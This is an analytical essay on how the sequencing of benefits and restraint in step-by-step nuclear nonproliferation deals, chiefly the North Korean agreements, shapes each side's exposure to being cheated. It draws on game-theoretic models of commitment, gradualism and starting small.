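# The order of benefits and restraint in step-by-step nonproliferation deals

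## What does a nonproliferation deal exchange, and why does the order matter?

In a nonproliferation deal, one or more states (the provider) supply benefits to another state (the recipient) that gives up part of its ability to build nuclear weapons. The restraint is whatever the recipient stops, dismantles, hands over or opens to inspection. The Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October 1994, is a typical case. North Korea was to freeze and eventually dismantle the reactors that gave it plutonium, a bomb material. In exchange, a US-led consortium was to build two civilian power reactors there and ship heavy fuel oil, and the two governments were to move towards normal diplomatic relations. The exchange collapsed in 2002 with neither power reactor finished.

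The usual benefits are fuel, reactors, money, sanctions relief and diplomatic recognition, sometimes with a promise not to attack. They differ in what the provider can take back. A provider can't recover oil that the recipient has burned, but it can stop work on a half-built reactor at any time. Sanctions relief ends a punishment rather than adding a reward, as Reid Pauly points out in *The Art of Coercion* (2025). A state that has threatened force can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, but Pauly's policy brief *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (2025) notes that a state may have to do a good deal to remove sanctions it has already imposed. A provider can therefore break a promise of sanctions relief by leaving its laws as they are.

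The mildest form of restraint is a freeze, in which the recipient stops running a plant but leaves it intact. In a declaration, it lists its nuclear sites, material and past work. Under inspection, it lets outsiders, usually the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), check that list. Disablement means removing or damaging parts so that a restart needs months of repair. Dismantlement means taking the plant apart for good, and removal means shipping bomb-usable material, or the spent fuel that contains it, out of the country.

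These forms differ in how quickly and easily a party can reverse them. A state can end a freeze in days but needs years to replace a demolished reactor. Declarations and inspections are only partly reversible, because the recipient can expel inspectors overnight but cannot erase what the other side has learned. According to Pauly, this is one reason states under pressure hold out, since a concession may reveal something new and invite another threat.

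### Why a promise to pay or disarm later may not hold

No court can make a state deliver oil or dismantle a reactor, so a state will keep a promise to do either next year only if it is still better off keeping the promise than breaking it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), used it to explain why states fight when some settlement would leave both of them better off. Two states can fail to settle even when neither is malicious and each knows the other's motives perfectly, because both foresee that one of them will later have a reason to renege.

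The problem is worst when the concession is itself a source of power. Fearon's example is Finland in 1939, which refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns believed Stalin would use them to press for more. The refusal may have helped cause a war that neither side wanted. A weapons programme is also a source of power, so a state that gives one up bargains from a weaker position afterwards, including over whether the other side must still deliver the benefits it promised.

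*Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a Duck of Minerva blog post on a formal model by the political scientist William Spaniel, explains what can keep a recipient from building the bomb after it has received its benefits. The provider pays again in every period, so a recipient that builds would lose all future payments and also bear the cost of building. If these together outweigh what the bomb would bring, the recipient stays with the deal.

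That answer works only for benefits that continue over time. A single large payment at the start gives the recipient no reason to hold back afterwards, since it has the money whether it builds or not. The model also leaves out secret construction, which providers worry about most.

Such deals also work only within a limited range. If the bomb is very cheap to build, the recipient can demand so much that the provider loses interest in a deal. If the bomb would bring the recipient a very large gain, the provider can credibly threaten to attack first, and that threat usually deters building without any benefits. In his later book, Spaniel (2019) finds that deals work between these extremes and last because of what the recipient would do if the benefits stopped.

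The programme's progress also matters. Tristan Volpe, in a chapter for the Carnegie Endowment (2018), argues that the more a state threatens to go nuclear, the less others believe it will stop once it has received the benefits. The political scientists Bas and Coe, who modelled the timing of such deals in 2018, expect agreements either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success. Cheating on a late deal would bring immediate conflict, a harsher punishment than the sanctions behind an early deal, yet the late deal must offer the state more. A state that foresees this better offer has a reason to refuse the early one and continue its programme.

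A recipient that disarms first risks losing the benefits it was promised. Spaniel (2016), in *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, describes a state that expects to lose its ability to build weapons. Its rival would like to promise continued concessions, but will renege once the weapons are no longer an option. The state might lose that ability for any reason, and dismantling its own plants would be one. Christopher Lawrence, in *Normalization by Other Means* (2020), a history of the Agreed Framework, finds that North Korea faced this problem. The plutonium programme was the main reason Washington was talking to the North Koreans, so it was their only bargaining chip. Had they given it up irreversibly for written promises, they could not have expected the United States to keep those promises.

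The two cases conflict because the provider keeps delivering benefits only while the recipient can still build weapons, yet the provider wants that ability to end. Lawrence concludes that the provider must match disarming steps with physical steps that are just as hard to undo. He interprets the power reactors as such a step, because builders who had spent billions of dollars on them would have wanted them to run. His evidence includes interviews, declassified papers and North Korean nuclear activity that rose and fell with the fortunes of the reactor project. It is suggestive, but it comes mostly from one case, and nobody finished the reactors.

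### Bargaining first, enforcement afterwards

States have to agree on a deal before they face the commitment problem of keeping it. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models both tasks together. In the first phase, two states hold out for different versions of an agreement, each hoping the other will give way. In the second, they carry out the agreed version, and each could gain for a while by cheating.

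How long that while lasts is central to the result. Fearon writes it as Δ, the time during which the other side can neither detect the cheating nor respond to it; the part of it between a violation and its discovery is the detection lag. Let z be what a state gets per year from honest cooperation, a the larger amount it gets per year while it cheats unanswered, c its yearly loss once cooperation has ended for good, and r the rate at which it discounts the future. Cheating brings a instead of z for the length of the lag, and then a loss of c for ever. Honesty pays if

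rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

and the deal is enforceable only if this holds for both states. Quick detection helps, and so does patience. A lopsided deal is harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has less to lose. With invented values of a = 1.5, c = 0.5 and r = 10% a year, an even split (z = 0.5 for each) survives a lag of up to 6.9 years. If one side gets only 0.2, the limit falls to 4.3 years. The years themselves mean little, but the drop shows why a bad bargain needs better inspectors.

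Δ includes the time needed to respond, so it depends on reversibility as well as inspection, and each irreversible step by the recipient lengthens it. A recipient that has frozen its reactor can respond to a missed payment within weeks. One that has demolished its reactor will notice the missed payment just as quickly but may need years to respond, and the provider can cheat during that time without consequence.

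Fearon concludes that when states care a great deal about the future, deals become easier to enforce but harder to reach, because it is worth holding out longer for terms that will last. If both sides expect any deal to fail, they have no reason to negotiate seriously.

He argues that states face both problems on almost any subject, including arms, trade, money and the environment. Proposed agreements on artificial intelligence have the same structure. Some states would supply AI benefits, and others would forgo developing the most capable, or "frontier", systems. The parties would first have to agree on terms, and then have reasons to keep them after states had received the benefits or given up the capability.

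### Four ways to arrange the steps

Since a promise may lose its force before it falls due, the parties care a great deal about who has to rely on one. The order of steps settles that. It determines each side's exposure, which is what that side would have lost, net, if the other had defaulted at a given moment. There are four basic arrangements:

- **Front-loading** delivers most of the benefits before most of the restraint. Example: the provider ships three years' worth of fuel in January, and the recipient starts to dismantle its reactor in December.
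- **Back-loading** delivers most of the benefits after most of the restraint. Example: the recipient sends all its enriched uranium abroad, and the provider lifts its sanctions a year later.
- **Action for action** matches each step by one side with a step by the other. Example: for every hundred fuel rods that leave the country, the provider releases one tranche, or instalment, of a loan.
- **Escrow** puts a benefit or an asset in the hands of a third party until someone meets an agreed condition. Example: the provider pays $500 million into a neutral bank, which passes it on when inspectors confirm that the plant is in pieces.

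Front-loading the benefits requires the provider to trust the recipient, and back-loading them requires the recipient to trust the provider. Trading action for action means that each side has to trust the other with less at a time. With escrow, both sides instead trust a third party, which must be willing to release the benefits if the recipient complies and withhold them if it doesn't. Pauly's brief, which reviews the scholarship on assurance, reports that step-by-step inducements guard against duplicity and can build trust when the other side reciprocates, but warns that benefits should not shift the balance of power, since that would make the commitment problem worse. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, a draft paper by Fearon (1996), gives one reason the size of each step matters. In his model, two states trade territory peacefully, a little at a time, as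 long as each transfer changes the odds in a war only slightly. War becomes possible if a single transfer can change those odds sharply, for example by putting one army across a mountain range.

In 1993 and 1994, Lawrence writes, the Americans and the North Koreans each tried to get the other side's concessions early. The IAEA wanted special inspections at two sites that might reveal how much plutonium North Korea had already made. The North Koreans did not want to give up that leverage until they saw substantial progress on the power reactors. But US law barred the delivery of key nuclear components to a country that was not in good standing with the IAEA. The American delegation had to ask experts what percentage of a reactor could be built without those components. The answer, later known as the "percent solution", determined when the inspections would be due. This dispute and another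 over whose reactors North Korea would get prolonged the crisis by more than a year.

### Deceit, delay and open withdrawal

A default is a party's failure to deliver its part of the deal. There are three kinds, and a safeguard against one can be useless against another.

Deceit means claiming to comply while breaking the deal. The usual example is North Korea's secret uranium enrichment programme, which US intelligence discovered while the plutonium freeze was still in force. The remedy is to detect cheating sooner by inspecting undeclared sites as well as declared ones, and to withhold some benefits until the inspectors have reported.

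Delay means that a party delivers late or only in part, without ever saying that it has stopped. The consortium's reactor work and fuel shipments in North Korea both ran chronically behind for lack of American money, which was plain to see without inspectors. A government can delay even when it means its promise, because it may lack control over the people who must carry it out. Pauly draws this distinction for threats, separating insincere ones from sincere ones that a leader loses control over. The Clinton administration knew that Congress would not pay for the reactors, and persuaded South Korea and Japan to contribute large sums instead. The useful safeguards against delay are fixed dates, money set aside before the recipient acts, and an agreed right to pause in return. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security,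 a Washington think tank, Nicholas Miller suggests government export credits and guarantees so that sanctions relief leads to actual trade.

In 2018 the United States left the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and reimposed its sanctions despite evidence that Iran was still complying. Better monitoring would not have helped Iran, because the United States withdrew openly. It helps to make leaving more damaging for the side that withdraws, or to order the steps so that the other side has not yet given up much that it cannot recover. Miller would have presidents consult Congress more closely before they sign, so that a successor has less reason to withdraw.

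One side's default can lead the other to default, and the parties then argue about who started it. According to Miller, North Korea began its enrichment programme after the United States had repeatedly delayed the promised benefits. Lawrence describes a more hawkish camp that sees the programme as proof that North Korea had always meant to cheat. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration accused North Korea of cheating and had the consortium halt oil deliveries and construction. North Korea then restarted its reactor. Wider inspections might have exposed the enrichment sooner, but they would not have prevented the delays in delivering oil.

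## How does the order of steps divide the risk of being cheated?

A party's exposure is its loss from what it has delivered and cannot recover, minus the value of what it has received that the other side cannot take back. If its exposure is negative, the party would come out ahead even if the other side defaulted.

Suppose a provider loses 60 by handing over a package of fuel and money, and the recipient gains 100 from it. The recipient loses 60 by closing a plutonium plant, and the provider gains 100 from the closure. The units are arbitrary, and real governments can only guess at such values. If both sides deliver everything, each has a net gain of 40.

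Assume for now that neither side can undo a step it has taken. If the provider delivers all the benefits first, it stands to lose 60 until the recipient closes its plant. If the recipient closes its plant first, the risk is just as large but falls on the recipient.

Splitting the exchange into rounds reduces the possible loss from being cheated. In each of ten rounds, the provider delivers a tranche that costs it 6, and the recipient then carries out a tenth of the restraint, with each tenth worth 10 to the provider. The provider is most exposed right after the first tranche, when it has spent 6 and received nothing. The recipient's reply puts it 4 ahead, so the second tranche leaves it only 2 down. From the third tranche on, the provider would have gained from the deal even if the recipient walked away. The recipient is never exposed, because it always moves second.

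### When the recipient can undo its restraint

That result depends on the restraint staying in place. The recipient might instead keep its plant in working order and be able to undo 80% of the restraint at any time. The provider would still give up 6 each round, but it would keep only 2 of the 10 it receives if the recipient defaulted. After k rounds, the provider's exposure would be 6k − 2k = 4k, or 40 after ten rounds.

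| Round | Nothing reversible: after the tranche | Nothing reversible: after the recipient's reply | 80% reversible: after the tranche | 80% reversible: after the recipient's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | −8 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | −10 | −20 | 22 | 20 |
| 10 | −30 | −40 | 42 | 40 |

*The provider's exposure in the ten-round example. Negative numbers mean that it would come out ahead.*

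Small steps therefore do not cap the loss when the recipient can reverse the restraint. They still help a little, since the provider's exposure peaks at 42 instead of the 60 it would face after paying everything at once. But the provider ends up exposed to 40 in every order. If it pays first, its exposure is 60 and falls to 40 once the recipient has complied. If it pays last, it starts out 20 ahead and is exposed to 40 as soon as it has paid. The order affects the provider's exposure only during the deal, because the final exposure depends on how reversible the restraint is.

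Small steps cap the provider's loss at 6 as long as the restraint from each step that would survive a default is worth at least the 6 the provider gave in that step. With these numbers, this holds when the recipient can undo no more than 40% of the restraint. If the recipient can undo more, each further round adds to the provider's exposure, even if the recipient has fully complied so far.

The recipient also risks less by going first if its restraint is reversible. If restarting the plant recovers 80% of what the recipient lost by closing it, going first exposes the recipient to a loss of 12 instead of 60. This is a reason to ask the recipient to begin with a freeze and not to offer much in return for it.

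### When the provider can revoke the benefits

The same calculation applies to the recipient if it has demolished its plant for good and the provider can revoke 80% of the benefits. The recipient's exposure then grows by 4 a round and reaches 40 after the tenth.

However, a provider that revokes a benefit may not recover what it spent. If it abandons a half-built power reactor, the recipient gets no electricity and the provider does not get its money back. Both sides can therefore be at risk at once, as they were with the unfinished reactors in North Korea.

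If each side can undo 80% of its own steps and recover 80% of what it gave up, neither is ever exposed to more than 1.2, and either can leave at almost any time without a loss. But little of the deal would survive a quarrel, since each side would then keep a gain of 8 instead of 40. A provider that wants lasting restraint must either accept more risk or, as Lawrence recommends, offer benefits that are about as hard to undo as the restraint.

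Parties may also disagree about how reversible a step is. In May 2018 North Korea blew up tunnels at its nuclear test site, and in June President Trump suspended military exercises with South Korea. In July the North Korean foreign ministry called the demolition irreversible but complained that the suspension was "a highly reversible step", since the American forces remained where they were. The full statement is in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Foreign Ministry Issues Spox Statement on meeting with US officials*.

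The ministry was right about the exercises. PTV News' *South Korea backs ending US military exercises* reports that South Korea's foreign minister had similarly told reporters the exercises "could quickly come back" if North Korea did not keep its commitments. The ministry's claim about the test site was weaker. Shortly before the demolition, The Diplomat (2018) reported a US intelligence estimate that North Korea could reverse the planned changes in weeks to months, though the analysts said the explosions might lengthen this. North Korea had reopened the site by 2022.

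### How long real steps take to undo

Engineers estimate restart times, which can be converted into percentages. Suppose the restraint is worth 100 because the provider expects ten years without new plutonium and values each year at 10. If the recipient defaults immediately and needs two years to restart, the provider keeps 20, which is the 80% case. If the recipient needs only six months, the provider keeps 5. The provider also keeps the value of any years of compliance before a default, because the recipient can't take them back. By that measure, the Agreed Framework delivered a lot, since it kept North Korea's reactor idle for eight years.

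Most published restart times are for Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site. It has a fuel plant, a small reactor that can make about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, and a reprocessing plant that extracts the plutonium from spent fuel. In 2007 North Korea agreed to disable all three in return for fuel oil and political concessions. US officials said that reversing all the disablement steps would take at least a year, according to Arms Control Today's *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant*.

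The most detailed estimates come from Siegfried Hecker (2008), in *Report of Visit to the Democratic People's Republic of North Korea (DPRK)*. Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured the plants in February 2008. North Korea had by then finished ten of the twelve steps on its own list, and he thought it could restart everything in six to twelve months. He expected a restart to take 12 to 18 months if North Korea also finished unloading the reactor and disabled or sold its stock of fresh fuel, but it never disabled or sold that fuel.

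North Korea could have restarted the most dangerous part of the site sooner than a single restart time for the whole site suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, a 2013 report for the US Congress, cites expert estimates that the reprocessing plant needed only six to eight weeks to restart. In another three or four months, North Korea could have extracted 7 to 8 kg of plutonium, enough for at least one bomb, from the spent fuel at the site without running the reactor.

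Dismantlement is the most permanent restraint, but it is slow. 38 North's *A How-To Guide for Disabling and Dismantling Yongbyon* (2019) estimates that disabling and dismantling the reprocessing plant would take 8 to 12 years, so even a recipient acting in good faith cannot finish early. A provider that delivers benefits on a fixed schedule will have delivered most of the benefits promised for dismantlement while the recipient can still turn back.

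| Step | Who takes it | What undoing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending military exercises | Provider | An order, at any moment (North Korea Leadership Watch) |
| Removing a state from a sanctions or terrorism list | Provider | A government decision, with nothing to rebuild |
| Sealing a working reactor | Recipient | Weeks, as in 2003 (Congressional Research Service) |
| Disabling the front end of a reprocessing plant | Recipient | Six to eight weeks (Congressional Research Service) |
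| Demolishing a cooling tower | Recipient | About six months, or less if the reactor can do without it (Congressional Research Service) |
| Exporting fresh uranium fuel | Recipient | About a year to make more (Hecker) |
| Leaving a half-built reactor to decay | Recipient | Starting construction again (Hecker) |
| Supplying fuel oil that the recipient burns | Provider | Impossible |

*Typical steps, from the easiest to undo to the hardest. The figure for exported fuel is an estimate for nearly 100 tonnes of natural uranium and would not hold for enriched uranium.*

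Demolishing the cooling tower was the most spectacular of these steps and among the least useful. North Korea blew it up in front of invited journalists in June 2008 and billed the United States $2.5 million. Kim notes in *The Torturous Dilemma*, a history of that year's talks, that the agreement had not called for the demolition and that the tower was already superfluous because the reactor had shut down a year earlier. Hecker estimated in his December 2008 slides, *Technical Assessment of DPRK nuclear program and prospects*, that North Korea could restart the reactor within weeks without a tower, using the roughly 2,500 fuel rods still inside.

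North Korea later ran the reactor without a cooling tower. Its engineers pumped in water from a nearby river, according to TIME. VOA reported that Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, had pointed out this shortcut in 2013, citing a reactor in Syria cooled with river water. A provider that had valued the demolition at six months of restraint would have given too much in return. The demolition may also have made cheating harder to see, because steam from the tower had been the clearest sign in satellite images that the reactor was running.

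A step can also reduce one danger and increase another. Unloading the reactor meant that restarting it would take longer, since North Korea would have to prepare new fuel. But it also left the spent rods in a pool at the site, available for reprocessing. After expelling the inspectors in April 2009, North Korea announced that it had reprocessed all 8,000 rods by the end of August. Hecker's trip report had urged letting North Korea reprocess the fuel once more under IAEA supervision, then shipping about 12 kg of plutonium out of the country instead of 50,000 kg of highly radioactive rods. This would have required restarting the reprocessing plant, which diplomats might have seen as a step backwards.

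The risk also depends on where the recipient keeps the parts it removes. North Korea stored all the equipment from the disablement, then moved some of it out of storage during a dispute in September 2008. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control analyst, told TIME that a serious deal would send the sensitive equipment abroad.

Time can make a reversible step permanent. Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea stopped building two larger reactors, which the CIA estimated could together have produced about 275 kg of plutonium a year. A halt in construction is easy to reverse at first, but by 2008 Hecker judged that neither reactor was salvageable. Part of the fuel plant had also decayed so badly during the freeze that North Korea abandoned the building. The small reactor, however, was running again within weeks of the inspectors' expulsion. That rapid restart is why a 2007 US Institute of Peace (USIP)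 brief treated a ban on maintenance as an important part of disablement. Officials at Yongbyon told Hecker that they would lose the ability to restart if such a ban lasted long enough, but they did not say how long.

How easily a recipient can reverse a step depends on its skills as well as its machinery. Volpe (2015) argues in *Proliferation Persuasion* that each technical advance makes it harder for a state to promise restraint credibly. In terms of the example, the same sealed reactor might be 50% reversible for a beginner and 90% reversible for a state with experienced engineers, so the provider should give the second state less for sealing it.

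Benefits differ just as widely. A provider that has delivered its oil can no longer threaten to withhold it. In December 2008 the United States tried to stop fuel shipments because North Korea would not agree in writing to let inspectors take samples. Arms Control Association's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling* reports that the United States had by then delivered its entire share of 200,000 tons. China and Russia still had fuel to deliver, but said they would continue their shipments.

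Washington had also taken North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism that October. The listing had barred North Korea from World Bank loans, among other things. A government can restore such a listing without rebuilding anything, but it cannot take back trade or loans the recipient has obtained in the meantime. The provider's risk from a delisting therefore depends on how quickly the recipient can benefit from it.

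### What a detection lag adds

The examples so far assume that the provider notices every default at once. Suppose instead that each round takes a month and the provider needs three months to discover that the recipient has secretly stopped complying. During that time it keeps paying 6 a month and loses another 18. If the recipient cheats from the first round, the provider loses 24 in total, even though no single tranche exceeds 6. In the deal with 80% reversible restraint, the delay raises the provider's exposure at the halfway point from 20 to 38.

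Smaller tranches do not reduce this loss. If the provider pays a quarter as much four times as often, it still hands over 18 in three months. To lose less, it has to shorten the lag or slow the payments. If it pays 3 a month, the extra loss falls to 9, but the deal takes twenty months instead of ten, and the recipient may well object to waiting.

A lag also uses up the time in which the provider could respond. The IAEA plans its inspections around the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming the necessary plants already exist and the other components are ready. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. According to IAEA guidance quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education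 Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors should detect a diversion in roughly the same time, though they may take longer in states where the agency has found no sign of undeclared activity.

A three-month delay in warning might therefore be acceptable for low-enriched uranium, but it would be far too long for plutonium metal. This is a reason to remove the most weapons-usable material early, while the inspectors are still becoming familiar with the sites.

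Cheating at a closely watched site can be detected very quickly. In 2008 Hecker was confident that North Korea could not reverse any of the disablement steps without the American and IAEA teams at Yongbyon knowing. In 2003, however, after North Korea had expelled the inspectors, satellites detected the reactor's restart and some activity at the reprocessing plant but could not confirm large-scale reprocessing. North Korea said that it had finished reprocessing its 8,000 spent fuel rods by the end of June. American visitors did not see the empty storage pond until the following January, and they could not confirm what had happened to the fuel.

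Cheating is even harder to detect at undeclared sites, because enrichment plants are small and give off few signals. Hecker concludes in his slides that outsiders could not verify North Korea's uranium work without its cooperation. According to the Belfer Center's *North Korea Nuclear Disarmament Could Take 15 Years, Expert Warns*, American intelligence agencies missed the construction of the enrichment plant at Yongbyon and learned how far it had progressed only when North Korea showed it to Hecker and his colleagues in November 2010. In the ten-month example, such a long delay in detection would let the recipient collect every tranche before anyone noticed the cheating, and the provider would lose as much as if it had paid everything on the first day.

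## When do small steps make cheating unprofitable?

The economist Thomas Schelling made the best-known case for small steps in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined two people who each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does too. Whoever pays second can save a million by cheating, so neither wants to pay first. If they pay in many small contributions instead, each can test the other's good faith without risking more than one contribution.

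Splitting a deal into small steps changes the incentives as well as capping the loss, as in the ten-round example. Someone who cheats on a small contribution saves little and forfeits the rest of the exchange. Schelling applied the same idea to threats. If a donor threatens to end all foreign aid over a minor misuse of funds, the recipient may not believe it, because ending the aid would hurt both sides. A threat to cut the aid slightly is easier to believe. Similarly, a provider is more likely to withhold one tranche than to abandon a whole deal.

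### The condition for an open-ended exchange

Suppose the provider and the recipient act at the same time in each round, with no fixed end. As before, each side loses 6 by taking its own step and gains 10 from the other's, for a net gain of 4 a round. A side that withholds its step while the other delivers gets 10 in that round, but the other side then stops and neither gains anything more. Cheating is therefore unprofitable if the later rounds would have been worth more than 6 to the cheater.

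Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a side puts on the next round compared with the current one. Honest exchange is then worth 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + …, which adds up to 4/(1−δ). Honesty pays if

4/(1−δ) ≥ 10, or δ ≥ 0.6.

The threshold of 0.6 is what a party loses by taking a step, divided by what the other side gains from it. The size of the steps cancels out. If the parties halve every step, the loss is 3 and the gain is 5, so the threshold is still 0.6. Smaller steps reduce what the victim of cheating loses, but they don't in themselves make honesty more attractive.

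Small steps help when the parties can take them more often, because the next round then comes sooner. A state that values next year's gains half as much as this year's has a discount factor (δ) of 0.5 if the rounds are annual, so it would cheat. If the rounds are quarterly, its δ is 0.84 and it would not cheat.

δ also accounts for the chance that there will be no next round. Suppose a government discounts the next round by 10% for the wait and sees a 35% chance that an election will end the deal first. Its δ is 0.9 × 0.65, or 0.585, so it has a reason to cheat even though it is fairly patient.

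If a cheat collects 10 in each of L rounds before the other side finds out and stops, honesty is at least as profitable as cheating only if δ^L ≥ 0.6. With three rounds of undetected cheating, δ has to be at least 0.84. Smaller, more frequent steps don't help if the other side takes just as long to respond, because the cheat then gains from more rounds. Fearon's enforcement condition gives the same answer. With a = 10, z = 4 and c = 0, it becomes e^(−rΔ) ≥ 0.6, where Δ is the time before the victim can respond. Small steps therefore make cheating unprofitable only if they shorten that time. They can do this for fuel deliveries, which both sides can count, but they can hardly do it for a hidden enrichment plant.

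Even when δ is high enough, cooperation is possible but not certain. If each side expects the other to withhold, both withhold, and neither would gain by delivering alone. Schelling suggested that adversaries first negotiate minor matters for practice, so that each learns that the other also values a reputation for keeping its word.

### The last-step problem

The condition above assumes there is always a next round. Suppose both sides know the tenth round is the last. In that round, a side that withholds its step saves 6 and loses nothing later, so both withhold. In the ninth round, both know that the other will withhold in the tenth whatever happens now, so they withhold then as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so the exchange never starts, however small the steps are or how patient the parties.

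Taking turns doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. In the ten-round example, the recipient loses 6 by making its tenth reply and gains nothing, since the provider has already delivered the last tranche. A provider that foresees this won't deliver that tranche, and the recipient then has no reason to make its ninth reply.

Disarmament has a natural last step, such as shipping out the final container of plutonium. In practice, states do finish some exchanges with a known end, perhaps because a small saving isn't worth a public breach. The economists Martin and Schlag study such exchanges between parties that break a deal only for a substantial gain. If neither side would cheat for a gain of less than 1, for example, neither will skip a last step to save 0.5, so the deal doesn't unravel from the end. But an exchange in which each side gives up 60 in total would then need 120 steps. Payments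 can be split that finely, but engineers would struggle to divide the demolition of a reactor into 120 steps of equal value.

### Steps that shrink without ending

A deal can also avoid a last step by letting the steps shrink forever, with each step ρ times the size of the one before, where ρ is less than 1. At every point, the remaining honest exchange is worth 4/(1−ρδ) times the size of the current step, and cheating is worth 10 times that size. Cheating is therefore unprofitable when ρδ ≥ 0.6.

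If δ is 0.9, ρ must be at least two-thirds. The parties can then start with a third of the whole exchange, so each gives up 20 out of 60 in the first round, then about 13 and 9 in the next two. After ten rounds, less than 2% of the exchange is left.

| Weight on the next round (δ) | Smallest ratio between steps (ρ) | Largest first step | Left after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.63 | 37% | 1% |
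| 0.90 | 0.67 | 33% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.65 | 0.92 | 8% | 45% |

*The fastest shrinking schedules that neither side gains by breaking, when each step costs 60% of its value to the other side.*

The parties can also limit the loss from a default by choosing a slower schedule. With a ratio of 0.9, the loss at the first step is only 6, but 35% of the exchange is left after ten rounds.

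Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, prove that no symmetric schedule can go faster than those in the table. In their model, two players choose a level of cooperation in each period and can raise it but never lower it, so a player can punish a cheat only by refusing to raise its own level further. The players can approach full cooperation but never reach it, whether in one step or many, because they would then have nothing left to withhold. If δ is 0.6 or less in the example, they cannot cooperate at all. Lockwood and Thomas mention disarmament as an application, because complex weapons may be hard to rebuild once a state has destroyed them.

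The shrinking schedules depend on each unit of restraint costing the same. If the cost rises as the exchange proceeds, cooperation stops well short of the goal. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, each player's benefit equals the other's level of cooperation, c, and its own cost is c²/2. Both would do best at a level of 1, but with δ at 0.8, they start at 0.4 and climb towards a limit of 0.8. At that limit, a little more cooperation costs each player 0.8 for every 1 it brings the other, so the ratio of cost to value has reached δ.

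The recipient's sacrifices probably grow in this way as it gives up a weapons programme. Surrendering its last bomb material is a bigger loss than closing an obsolete plant. A step-by-step deal could therefore stall with part of the programme still in place, even if nobody has cheated. Less would remain if the parties were more patient or the rounds more frequent.

The remnant may also be what the provider cares about most, since a state that keeps enough plutonium for one bomb is still a nuclear threat. Lockwood and Thomas also give a stylised example of this, in which each player's benefit jumps from 1 to 2 when the other completes its cooperation. Full cooperation would give each player 1.5 a period, but however patient they are, they get no more than 0.5, because neither has a reason to take the final step that would raise the other's benefit.

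A party would have a reason to take its last step if that step brought it a large enough gain. For instance, private investors might not come until the recipient has finished dismantling. A bonus from the provider is less reliable, because the provider may not pay it once the last step is done.

Reversible steps look better here than they did in the exposure figures. Lockwood and Thomas find that when both players can undo a small part of their cooperation, a cheat can gain more by reversing, but the victim can also punish it more severely by doing the same. The second effect is stronger. With any degree of reversibility, sufficiently patient players can reach full cooperation at once. This is consistent with the exposure figures because they measure what a party loses after a default, while the model shows whether a default would be profitable. But the result depends on both sides being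 able to reverse. If only the recipient can restart its plant, the provider gets no matching power to punish.

Who moves first in each round matters less. In the version with steadily shrinking steps, very patient players who take turns can do almost as well as players who move at the same time. But Lockwood and Thomas's two players are otherwise identical, and each sees everything the other does. Neither condition fits a provider with a large economy and a recipient with a secret programme.

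### Starting small to expose a cheat

Parties to a real deal also don't know how much the other side values the future, or how much it would gain by cheating. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson 1999) models partners who are unsure about each other and jointly decide how much to put at stake. According to Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, in the best outcomes available to these partners, the stakes generally start small and grow, and it quickly becomes clear who is trustworthy. Two trustworthy partners can establish cooperation however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

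The stakes must not grow too quickly, or an untrustworthy partner will behave well until there is more to take. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, explain this with a manager who doesn't know whether a new employee will shirk. The manager sets the size of each project, and only the employee knows what he would gain from a betrayal. When the manager can revise the plan along the way, the projects start small and grow gradually to full size.

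The numbers used above give a limit on how fast the stakes can grow. A partner with a δ of 0.4 would never cooperate for long at constant stakes. If it cheats now, it gets 10. If it behaves for one round while the stakes grow by a factor g, it gets 4 now and 10g next round, which it values at 4g. It will wait if 4 + 4g is more than 10, so the stakes have to grow by less than 50% a round to expose it by making it cheat at the start. The limit is lower for partners that are closer to being trustworthy. For a partner with a δ of 0.5, it is 20%.

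In Watson's model the partners raise the stakes over time, while in Lockwood and Thomas's each further step is smaller than the last. A partnership can keep growing or stay at full size for years, but a stock of plutonium runs out, so a disarmament schedule might begin with small steps, move to larger ones and then taper off. If both sides have a δ of 0.9, the steps could grow by 40% a round at first and later shrink by up to a third a round without giving an honest party a reason to cheat. A partner with a δ of 0.4 would still cheat, and be exposed, in the early rounds.

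Testing a government with small steps reveals cheating only if the cheating is visible and the government is already inclined to cheat. A government can deliver every agreed fuel rod while secretly enriching uranium elsewhere. Good conduct in the first year is also little evidence of how a government that takes office in the fourth year will behave.

*Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects played a prisoner's dilemma twice and could choose how to divide the stakes between the two rounds. In this game, each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Backward induction predicts cheating in both rounds, yet players put less at stake in the first round and earned more by doing so. The paper's explanation starts from the assumption that some people will cooperate on principle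 if they think the other player is likely to cooperate too.

Hua and Watson cite two later experiments with similar results. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2019) found that players with very little information about each other could build trust if they were able to start small. In Ye and colleagues (2020), the researchers set the stakes, and players cooperated more when the stakes rose gradually. These experiments support the basic mechanism, but the subjects were individuals playing for modest sums, whereas a government has opponents at home and may lose power before the exchange ends.

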